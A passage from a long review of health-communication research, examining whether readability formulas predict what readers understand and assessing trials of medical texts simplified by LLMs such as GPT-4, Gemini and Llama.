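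Length is another common difference. In 1996 Terry Davis, who later led the prescription-label studies, and her colleagues tested a simplified polio vaccine pamphlet on parents. It was much shorter than the official version and had instructional graphics. Slow readers are more likely to finish a short pamphlet, whatever its reading grade.

*Should We Be Afraid of Simple Messages?* (Meppelink and colleagues, 2015) examined how text difficulty and illustrations affect people with low and high health literacy. It is one of seven studies that Mac and colleagues cite for improved comprehension, and it gives some reason to doubt that pictures explain all the earlier successes. But a text can be made easier in ways that a readability formula does not measure, such as stating the main point first, so a benefit from easier text may not come from a lower reading grade.

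Simplification also may not help weak readers more than others. The title of Kim and Kim's (2015) study of consent information states that simplification improved understanding "regardless of health literacy level". If all readers gain equally, the gap between strong and weak readers stays the same.

Choudhry and colleagues (2019) reported that more readable discharge summaries were associated with fewer phone calls from patients and fewer readmissions. These outcomes matter more to a hospital than a quiz score. However, the researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the difference.

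Many earlier researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid grade, so a "grade 6" leaflet in one of their studies might score at grade 8 or 9 on SMOG. This makes it harder to tell whether the earlier successes came from simpler texts than those in the Australian trial.

### The diabetes foot-care figure

Papers that call for lower reading grades often include the same result. For example, *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* scored 200 chatbot answers about diabetes. In it, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that when the reading level of foot-care material fell from grade 11 to grade 6, the share of "students" who could understand it independently rose from less than 20% to more than 60%.

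Wang and colleagues credit this to a 1988 study of patients with skin disease, but the figures match the paper listed just above it in their references. In that paper, *Low-Literacy*, Overland and colleagues (1993) tested 85 patients with diabetes, not students. All were proficient in English, and 60% understood the grade 6 text. The journal article *Patient Education Materials*, cited at the start for the same figures, describes the material as dietary information, but it was about foot care.

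Overland and colleagues did measure understanding, with a cloze test. Each patient read the grade 6 text and one of the two harder ones.

| SMOG grade | Where the text came from | Average cloze score (standard deviation) | Could understand it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Written by the researchers' own team | 59.5 (11.8) | 60% |
| 9 | Existing foot-care material | 45.8 (22.2) | 21% |
| 11 | Existing foot-care material | 46.8 (22.0) | 19% |

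The percentages that other papers repeat make the difference look larger than the cloze scores do. The average patient filled in about 13 more words out of every hundred on the grade 6 text than on the grade 11 text. The share who understood the text independently tripled, probably because many patients scored close to the pass mark.

The grade 6 text was a new one, and its writers were free to choose what to include and how to explain it. Nobody reduced a grade 11 text to grade 6, although Wang and colleagues' wording suggests otherwise.

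Both trials used SMOG, and where they overlap, between grades 9 and 11, neither found that a lower grade helped. Overland and colleagues found an improvement at grade 6, which is lower than any grade Mac and colleagues tested. Neither trial can show whether a lower grade begins to help somewhere between 8 and 6 or whether the grade 6 text was simply better written.

The diabetes trial also provides the more encouraging evidence on weak readers. On the harder texts, patients understood less if they had left school early, rarely read, preferred tabloid newspapers or came from a non-English-speaking background. On the grade 6 text, two of these four disadvantages made no difference.

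The spread of the scores also suggests that nearly all the benefit of the grade 6 text over the grade 11 text went to the patients who struggled most. If scores fell evenly on both sides of the average, a patient one standard deviation below it would have scored about 48 on the grade 6 text and 25 on the grade 11 text, while a patient one standard deviation above it would have scored about 71 and 69. This is a rough calculation from one small study, but people who set grade targets hope for this pattern, and an average across mostly capable readers could easily hide it.

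Wang and colleagues took the foot-care figure as evidence that removing linguistic barriers can substantially improve what patients take in. In their own study, the answers from ten chatbots had median SMOG grades from 10.2 (ChatGPT 5.1-Thinking) to 14.6 (Doubao, ByteDance's Chinese chatbot), close to the range of the Australian texts. If the answers differed only in word and sentence length, the Australian trial would give us little reason to expect most readers to learn more from the one at grade 10 than from the one at grade 14. But the answers also differed in overall length and content, which could matter a good deal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure what patients understand.

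### Whether to keep using grade levels

Mac and colleagues support keeping readability formulas. They say a grade target could be a benchmark for people revising health information, and they consider the scores useful for monitoring large numbers of documents.

Mac and colleagues object to treating the reading grade as the goal. The trial suggests that lowering the grade has little benefit if writers only shorten words and sentences. They would rather writers spend the time on plain language, better formatting and testing with consumers. They recommend using readability scores alongside other tools, and being cautious about using them as a proxy for plain language.

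Mac and colleagues acknowledge that their attempt to isolate readability was artificial, and they expect real simplification to combine several strategies. Few good editors would replace "management" with "care" and leave a confusing paragraph as it was. But some writers do work this way when they have a readability calculator and a target score to meet, so the trial is realistic enough for their case.

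The trial also does not rule out using readability scores to sort documents. All four versions had the same subject and nearly the same organisation, so comparing them cannot show whether a hospital's grade 14 leaflets are generally harder to understand than its grade 8 leaflets.

Mac's doctoral thesis, *Optimising the health literacy and readability assessment of written health information* (2025), examined what role readability scores should have in designing health documents. It also aimed to produce a prioritised list of research questions. A strong candidate for that list would be a trial that compares texts at grades 4, 6 and 8 among people who read poorly, with researchers recruiting them in person and reading the test questions aloud. Half of the participants could get texts with only the words and sentences changed, and the other half could get texts that an editor had also reorganised.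 The trial would show whether low grades help the readers they are meant for, and how much of the help comes from the grade rather than the reorganisation.

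## Do scores agree with readers' ratings and test answers?

The Australian trial varied the grade of each text and kept almost everything else the same. Hospitals and chatbot developers, however, usually have many texts that differ in subject, length and quality, and want to know which ones people will struggle with. To see whether readability scores can help, researchers score a collection of texts and compare the scores with readers' ratings of how easy each text is (its perceived ease) or with tests of what readers understood or remember. The scores agree moderately with the ratings, but the evidence from tests is much more mixed.

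### Ratings of science summaries

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, reviewed research on plain language summaries, which explain scientific papers to non-experts. In the 18 relevant computational linguistics papers they found, Flesch–Kincaid was the most popular measure of the summaries' readability. They then compared it and seven other formulas with people's ratings.

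The ratings came from an earlier experiment by Tal August and colleagues, which used 60 summaries of ten papers that had been popular on Reddit. For each paper, experts wrote two summaries and GPT-3, an early LLM, wrote four. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small online tasks for pay, rated each summary's reading ease from 1 to 5. Cachola and colleagues averaged the ratings for each summary and asked five LLMs to rate the summaries on the same scale.

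| Measure | Correlation with readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, the best LLM | 0.56 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.37 |
| Coleman–Liau | 0.36 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.21 |
| Flesch–Kincaid | 0.16 |
| Spache | 0.13 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 |
| Linsear Write | −0.06 |

Coleman–Liau uses letters per word and sentence length. Like Dale–Chall, Spache uses a list of familiar words, but it is meant for young children's books. Linsear Write sorts words into easy and hard by their number of syllables.

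A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in step with scores, and 0 would mean no such tendency. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Flesch–Kincaid therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings, Dale–Chall for 14% and the best LLM for 31%.

Cachola and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation based on how often two measures put a pair of texts in the same order. For Flesch–Kincaid it was 0.08. Ignoring ties, this means that for two summaries picked at random, the formula would match the raters on which was easier 54% of the time, compared with 62% for Dale–Chall and 50% for a coin toss.

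These results are imprecise because they come from only 60 summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.40 for Flesch–Kincaid and from about 0.13 to 0.57 for Dale–Chall. The best LLM's lead over Dale–Chall and Coleman–Liau was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of the ratings were 4 or 5, so people found few of the summaries hard, which makes it difficult for any measure to predict the ratings well.

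### Why explaining a term can raise the grade

One summary of a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) scored 13.9 on Flesch–Kincaid (college level), but readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 on average. Cachola and colleagues point out that it defined ARDS as "a very serious lung disease" and explained why the scientists wanted a new test, neither of which the formulas measure.

In fact, a definition usually makes the score worse. Take the invented sentence "The test can detect ARDS." It has five words and, if the software counts "ARDS" as one syllable, six syllables. Adding the definition gives "The test can detect ARDS, a very serious lung disease," which has ten words and 15 syllables:

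Without the definition: 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 5) − 15.59 ≈ 0.5

With the definition: 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × (15 ÷ 10) − 15.59 ≈ 6.0

The grade rises by more than five levels, although only the second version tells a newcomer what ARDS is. Over a full page, the explanation would raise the grade much less, but the clearer text would still score as harder to read.

Abbreviations cause the opposite error, making difficult text score as easier to read. Cachola and colleagues cite a medical abstract about measuring "GCDC", a bile acid, in the blood of patients with jaundice. It scores at grade 10, while a children's article about generating electricity from artificial leaves scores above grade 16. They also compared ten collections of summaries and abstracts. Computer science abstracts written for experts had the second most readable Flesch–Kincaid score, after the summaries for children and ahead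 of all six collections meant for the general public or journalists.

Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers studying plain language summaries replace Flesch–Kincaid with Dale–Chall, Coleman–Liau and LLM ratings. They limit this advice to summaries of scientific articles and note that it may not apply to clinical notes.

### The same comparison on five collections

It is not clear that Dale–Chall is better in general. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared a larger set of measures across five collections of English texts. The table gives some of the results as Kendall's tau, which tends to be lower than the ordinary correlation. The table leaves out minus signs, so a higher number always means closer agreement.

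| Texts | What the scores should match | SMOG | Dale–Chall | Count of difficult words | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 science summaries | Level the writer intended | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 literary and factual excerpts | People's choices between pairs of texts | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 897 explanations by GPT-4 | Elementary, high school or graduate level, chosen by raters | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
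| 117 explanations collected by hand | The same three levels | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2,295 school science texts | School grade | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Dale–Chall does much better than SMOG on the science summaries, but these come from the same project by August and colleagues as the 60 summaries above. On the other four collections, it does about as well as SMOG or worse. So its advantage may be limited to summaries of research papers, where unexplained technical terms are the main obstacle.

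A simple count of difficult words matched or beat SMOG on four of the five collections. SMOG, like most formulas, adjusts for the length of the text, but the count is higher for longer texts, and length seems to matter to raters. For the GPT-4 explanations, which are the closest of the five to a chatbot's health answers, the number of syllables alone had a correlation of 0.47 with the raters' levels, almost as high as the LLM judge's 0.49. The more advanced explanations tended to be longer, which a grade level can't reflect. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and gets two pages may give up before the end, even if every sentence is at grade 6.

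Belem and colleagues also studied the reasons raters gave for 90 of their choices. Wording was the most common reason at every level. Raters who chose the elementary level often mentioned examples and analogies, and those who chose the higher levels often said the subject belonged in a later school course. So the formulas measure something people notice, but they don't measure whether the text gives examples or how much the reader must already know.

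### LLMs as judges of readability

In both studies, LLM scores agreed with people's judgements better than formula scores did. Researchers give an LLM the text and ask for a score, and sometimes for reasons. Cachola and colleagues instructed the models to score for an adult reader and not to use Flesch–Kincaid, because with a plainer prompt the models sometimes tried to calculate it. The LLMs' reasons for low scores often mentioned specialised terms or the need for background knowledge, which are sensible criteria.

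Belem and colleagues found that one version of the judge gave lower scores to texts containing numbers and names, such as "The Barber of Seville". On the school science texts, 81% of its scores were one of three values, on a scale of 0 to 100. A smaller model that other researchers had trained to rate readability did worse than nearly every formula, possibly because it gave almost any clear, grammatical text the same rating.

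The main problem is that the researchers checked the models' judgments against ratings, intended levels or school grades, not against what anyone understood. Newer models may agree with raters more closely than the old ones both teams used, but even a model that matched the ratings perfectly would only predict how easy Mechanical Turk workers would find a hospital's leaflet. These workers are paid to read and are probably much better readers than the patients the hospital worries about most.

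A developer could prompt an LLM to simulate a patient who reads at a fourth-grade level. The LLM would presumably give lower scores, but nobody would know whether those scores were accurate without data from such patients.

Miraida Morales analysed 501 health documents with language software for her doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, then asked 20 adults who were learning to read to judge how readable the documents were. The documents were hard for these readers partly because they were unlike stories, repeated few words and ideas from one sentence to the next, and did little to connect their points. Flesch–Kincaid measures none of these features. Morales also questions whether collections labelled "Easy to Read" are easy to read.

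Her results fit the older experiments on connecting words like "because". But 20 people is a small sample, they differed in what they found difficult, and their judgments of the documents' difficulty don't test comprehension.

### Ratings and answers from the same readers

Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension*, collected both ratings and test results, which show how far the two can differ. They used 716 health texts from five sources: articles in the medical journal *BMJ*, the *BMJ*'s lay summaries, the health website WebMD, hospitals' patient instructions, and Simple Wikipedia, which uses easier English than the main Wikipedia.

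The participants were 487 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, of whom 274 read texts and 213 listened to a computer voice reading them. Most had a bachelor's degree. The researchers did not report a health literacy test or compare rural with urban participants. For each text, participants rated its difficulty from 1 to 5, answered two multiple-choice and two true-or-false questions, and typed everything they could remember. These are the correlations for people who read the texts:

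| Formula | Perceived difficulty | Correct answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOG | 0.33 | 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gunning Fog | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

All four formulas predicted to some extent how difficult people would find a text, but none predicted how many questions they would get right. Whether a chatbot developer concludes that the formulas work would therefore depend on which of the two measures they use. Similarly, in trials of AI-simplified texts, readers' confidence rises more than their accuracy.

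The near-zero correlations with correct answers are weaker evidence against the formulas than they seem, because each text had different questions. ChatGPT wrote the questions and a doctor checked that they were relevant and appropriate, but that doesn't ensure they were equally hard for every text. Readers got 76% right on the *BMJ* articles and 72% on the lay summaries, although they rated the articles as much harder (2.59 against 1.76). ChatGPT probably wrote easier questions about the articles, or questions that people could answer by spotting a phrase, since people are unlikely to understand a medical journal better than its lay summaries.

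The researchers also dropped responses with fewer than a quarter of the answers correct, reasoning that these people were guessing. Some of them may have tried and failed to understand, and those readers matter most here.

Listeners who spoke only English at home averaged 28% on the questions. They made up more than three-quarters of all listeners, yet listeners as a whole averaged between 55% and 69% on four of the five sources. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that native speakers paid less attention, but it is hard to see how both sets of figures could be right.

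The result for recall is more favourable to SMOG. The correlation of −0.34 means that people remembered noticeably less of texts with more long words, although the abstract describes the formulas as unrelated to retention. Recall was measured as the share of the words people typed that also appeared in the text, so readers who paraphrased a technical passage would score low even if they understood it. The researchers partly addressed this by adding a second measure that gave credit for words with similar meanings, and the correlation was the same. Neither measure would detect whether someone remembered the right words but got the advice backwards.

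This fits McLaughlin's own recall test of SMOG and the Navy experiment in which recruits had to answer from memory. SMOG may therefore be more useful for predicting what people will remember of a page than whether they can find an answer in it. However, other features predicted recall better in Ahmed and colleagues' data, including the density of medical topics in a text, which had a correlation of −0.42 with recall.

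For listeners, none of the formulas correlated significantly with perceived difficulty or correct answers, and only SMOG correlated significantly with recall (−0.12). Listeners also did worse than readers, answering 66% of questions on the patient instructions correctly, compared with 86% for readers. Readability scores are therefore a poor guide to how well people understand health advice they hear from a voice assistant.

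### Cloze scores on 20 health texts

Cloze tests avoid the problem of uneven questions because nobody has to write questions. Among these studies, the comparison by Gemoets and colleagues best supports the formulas.

The researchers took roughly the first 250 words of each of 20 texts about allergies or coeliac disease and removed the titles and headings. The passages ranged from about grade 7 to grade 19.

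| Kind of text | Average grade | Average cloze score |
|---|---|---|
| Health columns and fact sheets | 9.9 | 57.4% |
| News features | 12.5 | 49.4% |
| Press releases | 13.5 | 43.7% |
| Home guides | 16.5 | 39.5% |

The correlation between grade and cloze score is about −0.97 across these four averages, but only −0.58 across the 20 separate passages. Averaging hides the passages that were easier or harder than expected for their grade, so the formulas look much better at comparing kinds of text than at comparing individual texts.

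The health columns and fact sheets also differed from the other texts in ways the formulas don't measure. They addressed the reader more personally, with the most personal pronouns, and had the most "if–then" sentences, which make cause and effect clear. Duffy and U'Ren described this pattern in good writers, so the correlation gives no reason to expect that changing the words alone would help.

The true correlation could be stronger or weaker than −0.58. Each of the 40 participants completed two passages, so each passage's score depends on only about four people, and chance differences between them would tend to weaken the correlation. But cloze tests and formulas may agree partly because unusual vocabulary worsens scores on both. A rare technical word is hard to restore exactly, even for someone who understands the passage.

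Gemoets and colleagues called the formulas a reasonable "first approximation" and warned that results from a group of mostly professionals may not apply to typical consumers.

### When readers differ more than texts

The readers were far more varied in *The Effects of Individual Differences and Linguistic Features on Reading Comprehension* (Ratajczak, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University. Ratajczak tested 200 adults in the UK, aged 20 to 88. Half were native English speakers, and half were native Polish speakers whose English ranged from beginner to advanced. Each person read four health texts and answered six questions on each text, four of them open-ended. They could look back at the text, and the Polish speakers could answer in Polish, so the test depended less on memory and spoken English than many others do.

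Scores ranged from 3 to 23 out of 24. Native speakers with higher education averaged 17.1, and those who had only finished secondary school averaged 13.7. Beginners in English who had completed further education, the stage between school and university, averaged 6.6.

Ratajczak then estimated how much each trait of the readers and texts changed the odds of a correct answer. The biggest influence was a combined measure of English proficiency and vocabulary. Readers one standard deviation above the average on this measure had about four times the odds of readers one standard deviation below it. The odds were lower for older readers and higher for those with more education or better results on each of three health literacy measures: defining medical terms, answering questions about a medicine label, and needing less help with hospital materials.

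Neither Flesch Reading Ease nor any other text feature predicted correct answers. Together, the text features accounted for less than 1% of the variation, compared with about 10% for readers' traits. Ratajczak concludes that guidelines for writing health texts may have limited value, and that it would be better to test readers' understanding and help those who struggle.

The results about readers are convincing, but four texts are too few to support the conclusion about writing. Two of the texts scored about 50 on Reading Ease and two about 70, a wider gap than the one between the chatbots in the Indian maternity study. But with only two texts at each level, an awkward question or an unfamiliar subject could easily hide the effect of the wording. The odds ratio for Reading Ease was 0.86, with an interval from 0.01 to 72, so the true effect could be very large in either direction. Ratajczak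 acknowledges that the study lacked the power to detect whether text features affect some readers more than others. Health services had also written all the texts to be easy to understand.

In Ratajczak's thesis, people who thought they had understood the texts well did score higher. But once Ratajczak accounted for their education, language skills, health literacy and age, their ratings added little to the prediction of their scores. The ratings mostly separated strong readers from weak ones, which doesn't show that a panel of readers can tell easy texts from hard ones and choose the clearest leaflet.

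### Sorting a collection and choosing one answer

These studies disagree partly because their texts and readers varied by different amounts. Gemoets and colleagues used texts spanning 12 grades and readers who were mostly professionals, so they had a good chance of finding differences between texts. Ratajczak used four texts and a very wide range of readers, so differences between readers were bound to outweigh differences between texts.

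A standard equation shows how much a narrower range of texts lowers a correlation. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new spread of scores divided by the old one, then:

new correlation = *ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If the texts varied only a third as much, the cloze correlation of 0.58 (ignoring the minus sign) would fall to about 0.23. With the same formula and readers, other influences such as subject and organisation would matter much more because the texts would be so similar. Several chatbots' answers to one question are probably closer to this case than to the original 20 texts.

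A narrow range of readers can also lower the correlation. Suppose strong readers score 90% on an easy text and 85% on a hard one, while weak readers score 70% and 40%. In a study of only strong readers, chance could easily hide the five-point gap, but the 30-point gap among weak readers would be obvious. The low correlations from well-educated samples may therefore understate how well scores order texts for people who read poorly. However, weak readers may find nearly all the texts too hard, which would again lower the correlation. None of these studies tested enough weak readers on enough texts to tell.

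A correlation of 0.58 can still be useful to a hospital with 1,000 leaflets. If scores and difficulty both follow a bell curve, nearly 90 of the 100 leaflets with the worst scores will be harder than average, compared with about 50 of 100 chosen at random. A hospital that picked the 100 with the worst scores would waste some effort on the easier ones and miss many hard leaflets among the other 900.

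The same correlation is much less useful for choosing between two chatbot answers. If two texts were picked at random from a varied collection, the one with the better score would be easier about 70% of the time. If their scores differed by only a third of a standard deviation, or very roughly one grade in the cloze study, that share would fall to about 57%.

Readability scores are even less useful for predicting whether a particular person will understand an answer. In Ratajczak's study, beginners in English got about 27% of the questions right, while native speakers with higher education got 71% right on the same four texts. A clinic would learn more about whether a patient will understand by asking a few questions about her reading and English than by using a more accurate formula.

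## Trials of medical texts simplified by AI

Hospitals and chatbot developers now use LLMs to rewrite medical text, and several teams have tested the rewrites on readers. The AI version helped in most of these trials, but its readability score did not predict well how much it helped. Some AI versions also left out or misstated information patients needed.

### Google's trial of 31 texts

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, ran the largest trial, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*. They tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, prompted to simplify text while losing as little information as possible.

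The researchers first needed a way to tell good rewrites from bad ones. Changes in Flesch–Kincaid grade had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of how much easier a rewrite was, so they used two other Gemini models as judges. One scored each text's readability from 1 to 10, following instructions the researchers had tuned to match people's ratings of 129 pairs of texts. The other split the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the rewrite, and gave penalty points for anything missing, distorted or added. The penalty was 1 point for a lost detail and 4 for an invented fact.

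The overall score for each version of the prompt was its average readability minus a tenth of its average penalty. Another Gemini model kept revising the prompt to raise this score, and the researchers stopped it after 824 rounds.

A one-point gain in readability outweighs two invented facts on this scale, so the method favours text that is easy to read. It also relies on ratings of ease rather than tests of comprehension.

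For the trial, they chose 31 short excerpts from medical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. They wrote two five-option questions on each excerpt without looking at Gemini's version. Within each subject area, they randomly assigned participants to one of six arms:

| | Original only | Simplified only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text visible during the questions | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
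| Text hidden during the questions | Arm 4 | Arm 5 | Arm 6 |

The paper gives the number of participants as 4,563, although its tables add up to 4,813.

With the text visible, people who read the original answered 44.3% of questions correctly, and people who read the simplified version answered 48.2% correctly. The gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3) is about one more correct answer per 26 questions. After allowing for blind guesses, which would be right a fifth of the time, people knew about 30% of the answers with the original and 35% with the simplified version. Hiding the text lowered scores by up to 9 points, but people who read the simplified version still scored about 4 points higher.

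The gain was much larger for biomedical papers, at 14.6 points (8.7 to 20.6). That is encouraging for health information, but it comes from only five passages and ten questions.

The researchers used short passages because, in an earlier pilot with long texts, they worried that participants were searching for answers instead of trying to understand what they read. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how people would cope with several pages of simplified text.

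### The lung-disease passage

The question with the biggest gain, 38 points, was about a lung disease called combined pulmonary fibrosis and emphysema. The original passage has 90 words in four sentences, and Gemini's version has 115 words in seven. Counting the disease's abbreviation, CPFE, as four syllables, the Flesch–Kincaid grades are:

Original: 0.39 × (90 ÷ 4) + 11.8 × (197 ÷ 90) − 15.59 ≈ 19.0

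Gemini's version: 0.39 × (115 ÷ 7) + 11.8 × (191 ÷ 115) − 15.59 ≈ 10.4

A drop of more than eight grades might seem to explain the gain. But Gemini also changed what the passage tells a reader who has no medical training:

| Original | Gemini's version |
|---|---|
| "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" | "damage to the lung tissue from emphysema, a disease that damages the air sacs" |
| "diffuse interstitial fibrosis" | "widespread scarring of the lung tissue, called fibrosis" |
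| "prominent remodeling of pulmonary vasculature" | "The blood vessels in the lungs also change a lot" |
| "increasingly recognized" | "becoming more common" |

The question was about what happens to the lungs in people with the disease, and the correct answer was "Lung tissue is destroyed, and scarring develops." The word "scarring" appears only in Gemini's version. People who read the original already had to know that fibrosis means scarring.

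Suppose an editor deleted Gemini's explanations of emphysema and fibrosis and kept only the two terms. The passage would then have 99 words and 170 syllables:

0.39 × (99 ÷ 7) + 11.8 × (170 ÷ 99) − 15.59 ≈ 10.2

The grade would improve slightly, but the reader would lose the word that gives the answer. So the change that probably helped most with this question did not improve the score.

The two questions with the next biggest gains, 28 points each, follow the same pattern. In a passage about a drug trial in mice, Gemini replaced "locomotor stimulation" with "movement", and the correct answer was that researchers measured how much the mice moved around. This passage's reading grade fell only from about 20 to 16, which is still college level. In a passage about the liver, Gemini explained metabolic processes as "the ways the body uses energy", which is nearly the wording of the correct answer.

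The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back at the text, so scanning for matching words is unlikely to explain all of it. People may still have matched words without understanding much, but a patient who learns that fibrosis is scarring has learned something useful.

The last row of the table shows a mistake. Doctors can recognise a disease more often without more people having it, so "becoming more common" changes the meaning. Neither question on this passage would have revealed the error.

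### Four studies with scores before and after

Guidroz and colleagues did not publish Flesch–Kincaid grades for their texts, but researchers in four other projects scored both the original and the AI version with a readability formula.

*Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026), a study done in Turin, compared two versions of an invented Italian hospital letter about a patient with chronic lung disease: the original and a rewrite by GPT-4. The researchers asked GPT-4 for simpler language, clearer organisation and explicit explanations, and did not edit the result. They recruited adults through social media and gave each person one version, depending on whether their age was odd or even. The 341 people in the analysis answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up.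 The researchers scored both versions with Gulpease, a readability formula for Italian.

Cork and Hopcroft (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, collected 23 fictional letters from specialists in eight fields and had ChatGPT-4 rewrite them for patients. Fifteen patient representatives from a medical school's volunteer list read a mix of original and AI versions, never both versions of the same letter, and rated how well they understood each one.

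The third project consisted of two studies. For *What's Going On With Me*, Eisinger, Holderried and colleagues (2025) in Tübingen wrote three German discharge letters about high blood pressure, diabetes and diabetic kidney disease. They included 72 pieces of safety information, such as which painkillers to avoid and why, and had GPT-4 rewrite the letters for patients. For *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*, Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) then gave 48 people trained to play patients both versions of one letter, in random order. The actors answered open questions in their own words with the letter in front of them. Two doctors judged whether each answer covered each piece of information, without being told which version the answer came from.

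In *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025), Philipp Prucker, Felix Busch and colleagues in Munich alternately assigned 200 adults with cancer to receive either a standard CT scan report or one simplified by Llama 3.3 70B and checked by a radiologist. Patients rated their own comprehension on seven-point scales, but the researchers did not test it.

| Study | Readability score, original → AI version | Tested comprehension | Readers' ratings |
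|---|---|---|---|
| Bert and colleagues | Gulpease 49.9 → 48.6 (higher is easier) | Median 2 → 4 out of 5 | Ease of reading, median 1 → 4 out of 5 |
| Cork and Hopcroft | Gunning Fog 12.4 → 11.4; no significant change on four other formulas | None | Overall understanding, average 3.1 → 4.5 out of 5 |
| Holderried and colleagues | Flesch Reading Ease about 40 → 60 | Information fully reported, 38.5% → 45.7% | None |
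| Prucker and colleagues | Flesch–Kincaid 13.7 → 8.9 | None | Odds of a higher comprehension rating about 13 times as great |

In the Turin study, the median comprehension score doubled while the readability score got very slightly worse. Anyone relying on the formula would have predicted no benefit. In the Tübingen project, Reading Ease improved by about 20 points, but the share of information that people fully reported rose by only 7 percentage points. The tests differed too much for us to compare the two gains in comprehension directly, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger improvement in readability score brings a bigger improvement in understanding.

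The Turin result has two weaknesses. About a quarter of the people who started did not finish the comprehension questions, though the gain would disappear only if every missing reader of the AI letter had scored 0 and every missing reader of the original had scored 5. The researchers also knew which letter each person had read when they marked the open-ended answers. In a second study, with 791 medical and nursing students and a longer letter, the median score rose from 3 to 4 out of 6, again with almost no change in Gulpease.

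Cork and Hopcroft's patient representatives clearly preferred the AI versions of the letters. Their average rating for understanding the language rose from 2.6 for the originals to 4.4 for the AI versions, and their agreement that they would need medical help to understand the letter fell from 3.7 to 2.2. They rated the AI versions much higher even for two letters that specialists had originally addressed to patients.

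Cork and Hopcroft think most of the formulas did not show the improvement because explanations made the sentences longer. They add that Gunning Fog, the one formula whose scores improved, counts long words. But SMOG also counts long words, and its scores did not change significantly. With only 23 pairs of letters, the difference between the two formulas could easily be due to chance.

Besides scoring the letters, Eisinger and colleagues found medical terms in 60% of the sentences in the originals and 15% of those in GPT-4's versions. GPT-4 explained nearly all the terms it kept. Its sentences were longer, with a median of 15 words compared with 8 in the originals, because doctors often write in fragments.

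### Whether weaker readers gained more

Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results on health literacy in *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT4-Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*. They recruited 553 patients through the online portal of Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Each patient read four notes from a set about hospital stays for pneumonia, heart failure, a diabetic emergency or a stroke, and answered four multiple-choice questions on each note. The questions covered why the patient in the note went into hospital, what happened there, which medicines to take afterwards and why a follow-up visit was needed.

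The average score rose from 1.9 out of 4 on the doctors' notes to 3.1 on GPT-4's versions, and the average reading time fell from 324 to 158 seconds. The gain was much larger than in Google's trial. One likely reason is that Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a detailed summary suited to a patient with low health literacy, so it could drop material that did not matter to the patient. The test covered only four main points per note, so it would not have shown whether GPT-4 had also dropped something important.

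Kumar and colleagues measured health literacy with three questions about people's own confidence and knowledge. One of these, about filling out medical forms, was also used by Mac and colleagues in Australia. Patients with lower health literacy by this measure gained significantly more from GPT-4's versions. In a preliminary analysis that adjusted for health literacy, Black patients scored 0.63 points lower than White patients on the original notes but only 0.22 points lower on GPT-4's versions.

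This narrowing of the gap is what advocates of plain language hope for, and it differs from the Australian trial, where easier wording did not narrow the gap. Part of the narrowing may come from the test, because patients who already scored 3 out of 4 on a doctor's note could gain at most one more point, while those who scored 1 could gain three. Self-reported confidence is also an imperfect measure of reading skill. In this sample, 73% had low confidence in their health knowledge, but only 10% had low confidence with medical forms.

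In the Turin study, the AI letter also helped people with less medical knowledge more. After adjustment, it raised scores by 1.7 points among people with no healthcare background and by 0.5 points among those who had one. People without a healthcare background had a median score of 1 out of 5 on the original letter. Bert and colleagues also measured health literacy, using a six-item self-report questionnaire called the HLS-EU-Q6. People with sufficient health literacy did better on both letters, so GPT-4 had not removed the gap.

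### Confidence and comprehension

Some trials measured only what readers thought they understood. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, ran two experiments in South Korea with 1,000 adults in total. Half had at least mild insomnia and half smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Each person read either a manufacturer's description of a treatment app for their problem or GPT-4o's simplified version, then rated how much they knew about the app from 0 to 4.

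In the insomnia experiment, people's average rating of their own knowledge rose from 1.29 to 1.61 with the simplified text and from 1.34 to 1.38 with the original. The results for smokers were similar. Even after reading the simplified version, people rated their knowledge below the middle of the scale, and the researchers did not test whether any of it was correct.

GPT-4o's versions also had bold type, clear paragraphs and emphasis on key points, while the originals were plain text. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the layout could have caused some of the improvement.

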